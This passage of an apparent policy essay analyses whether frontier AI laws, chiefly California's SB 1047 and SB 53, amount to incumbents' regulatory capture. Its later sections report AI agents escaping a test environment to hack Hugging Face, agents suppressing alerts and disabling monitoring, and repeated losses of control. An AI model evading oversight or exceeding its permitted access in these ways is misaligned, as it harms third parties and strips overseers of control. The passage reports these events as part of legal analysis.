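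The case depends on whether an agency can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that nobody yet had a robust and comprehensive set of tests. Daniel Carpenter, whose test for proving capture appears earlier, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. A drug is a defined product, but it is hard to say exactly what the regulated product is in AI, and nobody can put reliable odds on the possible harms.

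A licensing agency set up in 2023 would have had the power to refuse a model but no dependable way to decide when to do so. This would have been bad for both safety and competition, since companies could more easily influence decisions that rested on vague evidence. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised governments to start with safety standards and better information, and to leave licensing until the risks were clearer.

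### From licences to reports

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 followed roughly that course. It required companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP to report this to the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. It gave officials no power to block a release. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) noted that the order applied to systems more advanced than any that existed, so in practice it concerned the few companies planning the next generation. Because the threshold was so high, the reporting duty was a negligible barrier to companies behind the leaders.

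Congress never passed a licensing law. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published a framework in September 2023 that proposed a licensing body, but the framework went no further. Public opposition was probably not the reason, as Anderljung and colleagues cited polls in which 52% and then 70% of Americans supported requiring approval for some AI systems. A licensing law would also have faced legal challenges. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), developers could raise free-speech claims, dispute an agency's authority and demand fair procedures, though none of these would rule out regulation altogether.

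President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. His opposition would be surprising if licences were a dependable way to protect OpenAI from competitors, although he may simply have adjusted to a new administration.

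Lawmakers turned to transparency-only rules, which several of the critics had wanted all along. Sixteen days after their attack on licensing, Kapoor and Narayanan called in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, for mandatory transparency reports from generative AI companies. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* likewise favored incident reporting and audits under government oversight over a single AI regulator. California became the main testing ground for rules on frontier developers, and powers to block a release did not return to the debate until 2026.

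## California's SB 1047 and the claims of harm to startups and open source

California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers, Senate Bill 1047, was less strict than the licensing Altman had proposed but stricter than a transparency-only rule. It would have required developers to test their largest models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but they would not have needed permission to train or release a model. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Legislators amended it repeatedly and passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

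Because the bill never took effect, nobody could measure its impact on start-ups or safety. The evidence is the bill's text, which changed a great deal in seven months, and the record of who asked for what during that time.

### What the final bill required

The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the same duties. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

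The dollar figures dealt with Ball's objection that a fixed compute threshold comes to cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million. If prices halve, the same training run costs $50 million and falls outside the bill, which then covers only developers that still spend more than $100 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol that described its tests for "critical harm". The developer had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something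 that would be a crime if a human did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

The bill would also have required the developer to take reasonable care to add safeguards before release, undergo an independent compliance audit every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign an annual statement, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

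Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. Courts could also award damages, which had no such cap and would be far larger after a catastrophe. The GDPR gave websites a reason to avoid small suppliers, but SB 1047 would not have given customers the same reason, because developers could not use contracts to pass this liability on to them.

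Much of the argument over the bill concerned wording that legislators later changed.

| | First draft, February 2024 | July 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million |
| Fine-tunes covered in their own right | None | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
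| Company's statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, no perjury clause |
| Shutdown duty | Copies held by "a person" | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |

### Start-ups and the threat of jail

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, led the public campaign against the bill. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives.

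The claim that the bill would burden start-ups was partly true of the first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It had no dollar threshold, and it covered any model that could "reasonably be expected to have similar performance" to one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A start-up that cheaply matched the leading developers would have had the same duties as them. In May, Wiener (2024) acknowledged good-faith concerns about smaller developers and academics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. By mid-June the bill had a $100 million threshold.

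In July, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered in August that it "applies to startups because of its arbitrary and shifting threshold". The firm was right that the bill had no exemption for small or new companies, so it would have covered a start-up that spent more than $100 million on computing for one model. The firm was also right that the fine-tuning clause, section 22602(e), did not yet have a dollar threshold. Legislators added one of $10 million later that month.

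The firm's other arguments were weaker. It cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1, as evidence that the fine-tuning clause would soon apply to many companies. But their developers had trained them from scratch, and the clause concerned people who fine-tuned a model that was already covered. Wiener had written in July that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 FLOP, so there was no covered model to fine-tune. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, which was not true of any version. The clause it cited described which modified copies the original developer was responsible for.

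Y Combinator's best-known claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It referred to section 22603, which at first required a developer to certify, under penalty of perjury, why it had concluded that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. Wiener called the claim "categorically false" because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, not making an honest mistake about a model's risks, and he was right about every version of the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had more accurately warned, in *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, of jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state.

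In August the firm made the better argument that executives would have to swear, under penalty of perjury, to guesses such as how much harm a model might cause, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk. Start-ups would have to hire lawyers for this, while large companies have them on staff. The law firm Orrick (2024) confirms that the perjury clause was still in the bill in mid-July. The August amendments removed it, so this objection did not apply to the bill that reached Newsom.

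The two sides also disputed whether companies could escape the bill by leaving California. Y Combinator said that companies elsewhere would be free of the burden, and Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text did not say so. The final version didn't either, which would have left the question to the courts.

The final bill would have been hardest on a challenger training its first covered model. The hypothetical compliance cost used earlier, $10 million a year, would be a tenth of the cost of a $100 million training run. Courts could also consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. Incumbents' existing practice would then have become part of the standard for newcomers, much as Salop and Scheffman described.

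One amendment made the bill harder on companies trailing the leading developers. Under the first draft, a developer could skip most of the duties if its model would score below an already cleared model on all the relevant benchmarks. Chamber of Progress' *New state agency would be required to certify AI models* complained that this rewarded new companies for not outperforming old models. However, the exemption also let a trailing company rely on the leader's tests. A state Assembly committee removed it in June, so any trailing company that spent more than $100 million on a model would have had to meet all the duties.

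### Open models and other people's fine-tunes

The open-source objection was more serious because it could be true even if the bill covered no start-ups. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies give away, and in 2024 the most important were Meta's Llama models. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, argued that original developers would stop releasing their models openly if they were liable for other people's misuse. A start-up with no duties under the bill could then have lost the model its product depended on.

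Critics objected to the shutdown duty, to the reporting of incidents, and to responsibility for modified copies.

Y Combinator wrote that the bill's "kill switch" and testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might later switch off. The first draft gave them some reason to worry, because it defined a shutdown as stopping every copy and derivative within the control "of a person" without saying which person. Wiener had replied in May that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession.

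The July text applied the shutdown duty to "a covered model" and to derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz argued that the words about control limited the duty only for derivatives, so a developer would have to be able to shut down its original model wherever it was. But the bill also classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so copies on other people's computers were already outside the duty. The final text removed any doubt by adding the same limit to the model itself. Y Combinator's claim was therefore a possible reading of the first draft and an unlikely reading of the July text, but it was false under the final bill. Companies that used closed models were more exposed to a shutdown, because they depended on the developer's own computers.

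The California Chamber of Commerce claimed that reporting safety incidents was incompatible with open source because a developer would have to monitor every later use of its model (CalChamber 2024). In every version of the bill, the 72-hour reporting deadline began only when the developer learned of an incident, and the final version covered modified copies only if the developer controlled them.

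**Responsibility for fine-tunes.** In June Andrew Ng objected that model builders could be liable for harm other people cause with their models, which he thought no builder could prevent. He wanted lawmakers to regulate applications instead of the technology, which he compared to an electric motor that can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

His objection was strong against the first draft. Section 22603(d) required a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities to have reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using its model to create a derivative that caused a critical harm. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train its safeguards away, so a developer could hardly have met that duty and still released the weights. The draft would have come close to banning open releases, except for models whose developers could show that they were not dangerous.

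The final bill required reasonable care and divided responsibility according to the cost of fine-tuning. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million.

- If a company spends $50 million fine-tuning a covered model, it has made a new covered model and takes on the duties itself.
- If it spends $20 million, it has made a derivative, and the original developer must take reasonable care that the derivative does not cause a critical harm.
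- If it spends $1 million, the result is neither, because the final definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

The last result may have been a drafting mistake. A court might still have held the original developer responsible for a cheap fine-tune, because the bill required the developer's tests to consider how others could modify the model. The claim that developers would be responsible for other people's fine-tunes was therefore true of the first draft and partly true of the final bill.

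Wiener mainly replied that developers of any size could already be sued under ordinary negligence law if their models caused harm. Andreessen Horowitz answered that software contracts usually block such claims. But the case it cited bars claims for purely financial loss, while SB 1047 was mostly about deaths and physical destruction. Wiener had the better argument here, although a specific statute and a state official with the power to enforce it would still have made a lawsuit more likely.

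The practical question was whether Meta would have stopped releasing its models openly. Llama 3.1 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the bill would not have covered it and start-ups could have gone on using it, but a later generation would probably have been covered. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, published by the campaign for the bill, explained that a developer could release any covered model openly after testing it and reasonably judging it safe. Openly releasing a model that showed no sign of danger would have required little more than the tests.

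If a model had worrying test results, taking reasonable care would have been easier for OpenAI than for Meta, because an open developer loses control of its model at release. Meta also earned little from Llama directly, so it would have lost less than OpenAI by withholding a doubtful model. Unclear liability might have made Meta cautious, as the GDPR did with website operators.

The bill might have discouraged some of the largest open releases, but it would not have banned any. Supporters would reply that it was meant to discourage the release of models that could help someone kill large numbers of people. How much start-ups would have lost depends on how often Meta would have been unsure about releasing a model, and nobody could know that in 2024.

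### Who opposed the bill and who supported it

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI had asked Congress to require licences a year earlier, but in August 2024 it opposed this state bill, which required none. It argued that the federal government should write such rules. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointed to this contrast, describing his bill as milder than the licensing Altman had recommended. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, months before start-ups became vocal. The big companies were therefore not just following public opinion.

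In July Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm occurred and the removal of a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators removed the division from the bill and narrowed the penalties. In late August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. A few days later Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, wrote that California should probably pass it.

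If the bill were a case of pulling up the ladder, we would expect the largest companies to support it and small ones to oppose it. Start-ups and their investors did oppose it, but so did the largest companies. Chamber of Progress, a trade group with Google and Amazon among its partners, had warned in February that the bill "cements the biggest tech players as winners". If the group was right, some of its partners were campaigning against a law that would have protected them. More likely, Google expected the costs to exceed any advantage over rivals, especially since the bill exempted most of those rivals.

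The bill's two supporters, Anthropic and xAI, do not fit the accusation well either. Both were smaller than Google and Meta and likely to train covered models, so a fixed compliance cost would have taken a larger share of their revenue. Anthropic already had a published safety policy, so it would have had less to change than a competitor without one. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies and still opposed the bill. Anthropic's main requests would have lightened the duties of every covered developer, which looks more like weakening the bill than pulling up the ladder. A sincere belief that the risks were real would explain Anthropic's position equally well.

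The bill's opponents had interests too. Andreessen Horowitz described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers, and Meta's strategy depended on open releases. Lovely writes in *Lies and deception* that OpenAI's letter offered few arguments of its own and cited the opposition of Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress. The best-resourced lobbying tried to stop the bill, so if SB 1047 is evidence of capture at all, it is evidence of the kind that Moss and Carpenter consider most common today. This doesn't prove capture, because Newsom may have vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave.

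### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention start-ups. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model doing simple tasks, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

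The investors said that the bill covered too many developers, while Newsom's first objection was that it covered too few. No single threshold could satisfy both. Lowering the $100 million threshold to reach smaller models would impose testing and audits on the companies that Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect, and raising it would exempt more of the models that worried Newsom. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, summarized the veto message as arguing that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

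The first draft partly addressed the objection Newsom later raised. Its clause on models with "similar performance" would have covered a cheap model that matched the general abilities of an expensive one, though it might still have missed a small model that was dangerous in only one field. Wiener dropped the clause while trying to protect start-ups, and the bill Newsom vetoed covered models based only on compute and cost.

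His objection still has some merit. Because training keeps getting cheaper, a dangerous ability that first appears in a $100 million model may later appear in one that costs $5 million, which the bill would not have covered. Its supporters could reply that a law covering the largest models, where new dangers usually appear first, would at least give the public some warning. The gap in coverage is a reason to watch smaller models as well, but it does little to justify leaving the largest ones without any binding rule.

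Regulating how AI is used would avoid the problem of thresholds. It would also move the duties to hospitals, banks and other businesses that deploy AI, many of them smaller than the developers, as Google and Microsoft had wanted in Brussels. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that if developers are allowed to build a dangerous system, later restrictions on its use are nearly impossible to enforce. This argument is more convincing for a terrorist with a downloaded model than for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, since the bank already has regulators.

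After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to study frontier AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill that followed their report as narrower than SB 1047, relying on transparency and dropping the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

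## California's SB 53, the law Anthropic backed

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law written specifically for frontier AI and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. SB 53 is a better test of the ladder-pulling charge than SB 1047, which most incumbents fought, because an incumbent publicly backed SB 53 and it passed.

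### Two tiers of duties

SB 53 requires only transparency, and it sorts developers into two classes. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are as follows.

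| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report on each new frontier model | Every frontier developer | By the day of release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Every frontier developer | 15 days after discovery |
| Warn a suitable authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | 24 hours after discovery |
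| Let safety staff take serious concerns to officials without retaliation | Every frontier developer | Continuous |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Yearly review, with changes and reasons published within 30 days |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
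| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large frontier developers | Monthly updates to whoever raised the concern |

The basic report is short. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer can put all of this in its system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

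In its framework, a large developer must explain how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover the dangers of using its own models inside the company. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and to which the model contributed in one of several listed ways. These include helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control.

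The law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes but sets no standard for how good that framework must be, so a company can stay within the law by following a weak one. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less.

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that skipped a required report would break the law without risking that penalty, although employees of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. SB 1047 would have allowed far larger penalties.

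### What the Assembly added and then removed

In May 2025, the Senate voted 37 to 0 for a much smaller bill that dealt with whistleblowers and with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener added the publishing duties in July, and the Assembly then changed them twice.

| | Early July 2025 | Amendments of 16 July | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue line | None | $100 million | $500 million |
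| Duties below the revenue line | Not applicable | None | Basic report, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Who can change the definitions | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty per violation | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |
| Loss of control of a model is reportable if it causes | Death, injury or property damage | Death, injury or property damage | Death or injury |
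| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summary to the state |

The audit clause came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Critics had objected that there were few qualified auditors, so the committee delayed the audit requirement until 2030 to let the profession grow. The clause was removed seven weeks later.

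In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts and said they were meant "to address opposition concerns", but it did not record who had asked for which. The clearest link to a particular company is in the July amendments, where the committee noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned a $100 million revenue threshold in its own proposal for a transparency law. The trade groups opposing the bill wrote that they appreciated two of the later changes, which reduced the detail required in the framework and replaced full assessments with summaries.

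Most of the September cuts seem to have weakened the bill. The audits, higher penalties and public reports on internal use would all have applied to large developers, so removing them lightened the incumbents' duties without hindering followers. The committee's explanation is stronger evidence of influence than most accusations of capture rest on. It still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the opponents included general business groups as well as AI companies, and because a legislator could sincerely think a modest law was better than none.

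Raising the revenue threshold was the opposite of ladder-pulling, because it freed companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from writing a framework and publishing risk assessments. But the same amendments extended the law to companies with less than $100 million in revenue that pass 10^26 FLOP. Under the July text, these companies had no duties, however much computing they used. Under the final law, even a start-up with billions from investors and no sales must publish the basic report and disclose incidents once it passes that threshold. This was the only one of the main September changes that added to a newcomer's burden, and it added very little.

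The Attorney General's lost power is harder to classify. The July text barred the Attorney General from bringing in poorly funded developers, or those far behind the leaders, without a new law. Followers therefore had little to fear from the power and might have gained from it, because the Attorney General could have raised the compute threshold as computing got cheaper. The Department of Technology must now advise the Legislature on the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only legislators can change them.

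### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after legislators published the cuts. In its letter to the committee, the company objected to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and praised SB 53 for exempting smaller companies. It argued that SB 53 would formalize what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did, and that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete.

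The first argument is what a critic would expect from a company that wanted a rule it could meet for free, as in Salop and Scheffman's account of mandatory standards. The second is the usual case for a minimum safety standard. Both can be true, so what matters is which rivals would face new costs. These were mainly large companies that had disclosed less than Anthropic, such as Meta and xAI, which could easily afford to comply. The law required almost nothing of small companies trailing the leaders. If Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors, this law could burden only those its own size or larger. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, nonetheless accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two weeks after Newsom signed the law.

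The bill's opponents made the request that came closest to ladder-pulling. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote a joint letter with two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. They complained that the bill focused on large developers and left out small ones that could build dangerous models. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had matched leading American models with much less computing. Changing the bill to address this complaint would have put the full duties on smaller companies trying to catch up.

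The groups may not have wanted that law. They had made the same argument against SB 1047, and it could equally justify passing no law at all. The rest of their letter asked for lighter rules, including 60 days to correct violations before any penalty and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. Removing the revenue threshold would not have brought DeepSeek under the law either, since its models had used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

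OpenAI was not registered as a supporter or an opponent. In August 2025 it had written to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law adopts only a small part of this idea, in that the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting standard if it is at least as strict as California's. OpenAI's proposal would mostly have helped companies that were already dealing with several governments. It might have given them a slight advantage over newcomers, but any developer could sign the European code.

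Meta also stayed off both lists, and it called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. In the month before the final vote, it had set up a political committee in California to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation of AI. Andreessen Horowitz was also on neither list. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, credited the law with considering start-ups but warned that regulating how companies develop AI risked squeezing them out and entrenching the biggest players. That worry was reasonable for the first draft of SB 1047 but is hard to apply to SB 53, under which a start-up training models below 10^26 FLOP has no obligations and one above that threshold must provide a short report and notice of serious incidents.

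Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. Some small AI companies registered support, including Elicit, which makes a research assistant, and Scorecard, which makes tools for testing AI systems. Y Combinator, which was prominent in 2024, did not register a position.

### The cost of complying

The legislative analyses estimated the state's costs but not the developers'. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. That estimate seems to date from the version of the bill in which the Attorney General received the incident reports.

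If a developer needed a team of the same size and cost, it would pay 0.4% of revenue at $500 million and 0.004% at $50 billion. The real cost could be several times higher, because lawyers and technical evaluators are expensive and someone has to assess each new model. The burden would be heaviest, relative to revenue, for a company that has just passed $500 million, but by then it would already have paid for training runs that cost far more than the $10 million a year assumed in the earlier example.

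The bill's sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That weakens the claim that SB 53 is a barrier to entry, but it also raises doubts about whether the law improves safety.

### How far the law went beyond voluntary practice

By the time SB 53 passed, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published some form of safety framework. They were less consistent about publishing the results. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own deadline for finalising a safety framework that spring, then released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

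SB 53 would have made the Google and xAI delays unlawful, assuming those models passed the compute threshold, because it requires large developers to publish risk summaries by the day of release. Calling a release experimental probably wouldn't exempt it, because the exemption covers access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for anything. In that respect the law requires slightly more than some incumbents were doing, and it applies to Google as much as to xAI. The Legislature said it acted because major developers did not all report consistently, even though they had made publishing frameworks a best practice.

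The law did less to improve the quality of safety work. A developer can lower its own standard by publishing a new framework and a justification, and nobody outside the company has the job of checking whether its tests were any good. The law's effect on disclosure is also hard to isolate, because the EU's Code of Practice has called for similar documents since August 2025.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Keeping the two separate lets a company promise more in public than a court could enforce, although SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

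### Complaints, incidents and a lawsuit

The first prominent complaint came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and had classed it as highly capable in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's published framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models in that class, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. That would also have broken SB 53.

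OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. It acknowledged that its framework was unclearly worded but said it was confident it had complied. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow one's own framework, so OpenAI's sincerity would not settle the matter. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and OpenAI, which wrote it, would benefit if the court found it ambiguous.

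Incident reports are harder to assess because the law exempts them from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of them in 2027. Until then, outsiders can only compare the events they know about with the law's definition of an incident.

The best-known event is the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and public accounts of the intrusion describe stolen credentials and unauthorised access but no one being hurt. Only the fourth kind might apply. It covers a frontier model using "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that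 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI could argue that breaking out of a network is not deception. It could also argue that the episode did not make a catastrophe more likely, though that is hard to argue about an unsupervised cyberattack by hundreds of agents. The exclusion for tests probably would not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of the developer. The intrusion was arguably reportable, but a careful lawyer could have advised otherwise.

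The answer would have been much clearer under the July 2025 text, which counted a loss of control that damaged property as a critical incident. The text defined property to include intangible property, which probably covers a company's compromised systems. The September amendments deleted those words. The public lost little in this case, because OpenAI announced the intrusion on 21 July, soon after Hugging Face had alerted it. The deletion matters more for other episodes. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

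Another episode fits the fourth definition better. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This happened in ordinary use, not in a test, but a regulator would still have to show deception and a greater risk of catastrophe.

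California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena, which his office described in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

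The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It also reports that OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each occasion as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000,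 less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the orders and giving up the profits would probably matter more to OpenAI than either penalty.

This somewhat supports Dickinson's preference for general law, since prosecutors could act without a statute written for AI. But the suit came four months after the intrusion, and SB 53 was supposed to give officials earlier warning. Its framework duty already covered the risks of a company's internal use of its models, but the July and October episodes suggest that disclosure alone had not made controls on those risks reliable.

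### The auditor laws of 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both began in 2025, while legislators were arguing over audits in SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, chaired the committee that added the audit clause to SB 53. As introduced, her bill required AI auditors to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest.

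Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, supported Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. Under the bill's first version, the state would approve private bodies to certify developers who volunteered, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This closely resembled the private governance that Ball had proposed. It also carried a competitive risk that SB 53 did not, because an incumbent could easily pay for certification while a small rival might face the same lawsuits without protection.

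In those forms, neither bill restored the audit requirement that SB 53 had lost. The deleted clause would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, give the auditor the information needed to judge whether it had followed its own framework, and send a summary to the Attorney General. Rules for auditors or a voluntary certificate do not force a reluctant company to open its records, but they do help answer the objection that California had too few qualified auditors, which had pushed the audit requirement back to 2030. Members of Congress have since taken up mandatory audits, and one proposal described by Reuters would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits.

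## New York, Illinois and the choice between compute and revenue thresholds

Illinois adopted an audit requirement in 2026, a year after California dropped its own. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July, a few months after New York finished rewriting its frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois and New York both ended up with California's two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. New York had started with a different test, so comparing the versions of its law shows what difference the choice of threshold makes.

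### How New York changed its test

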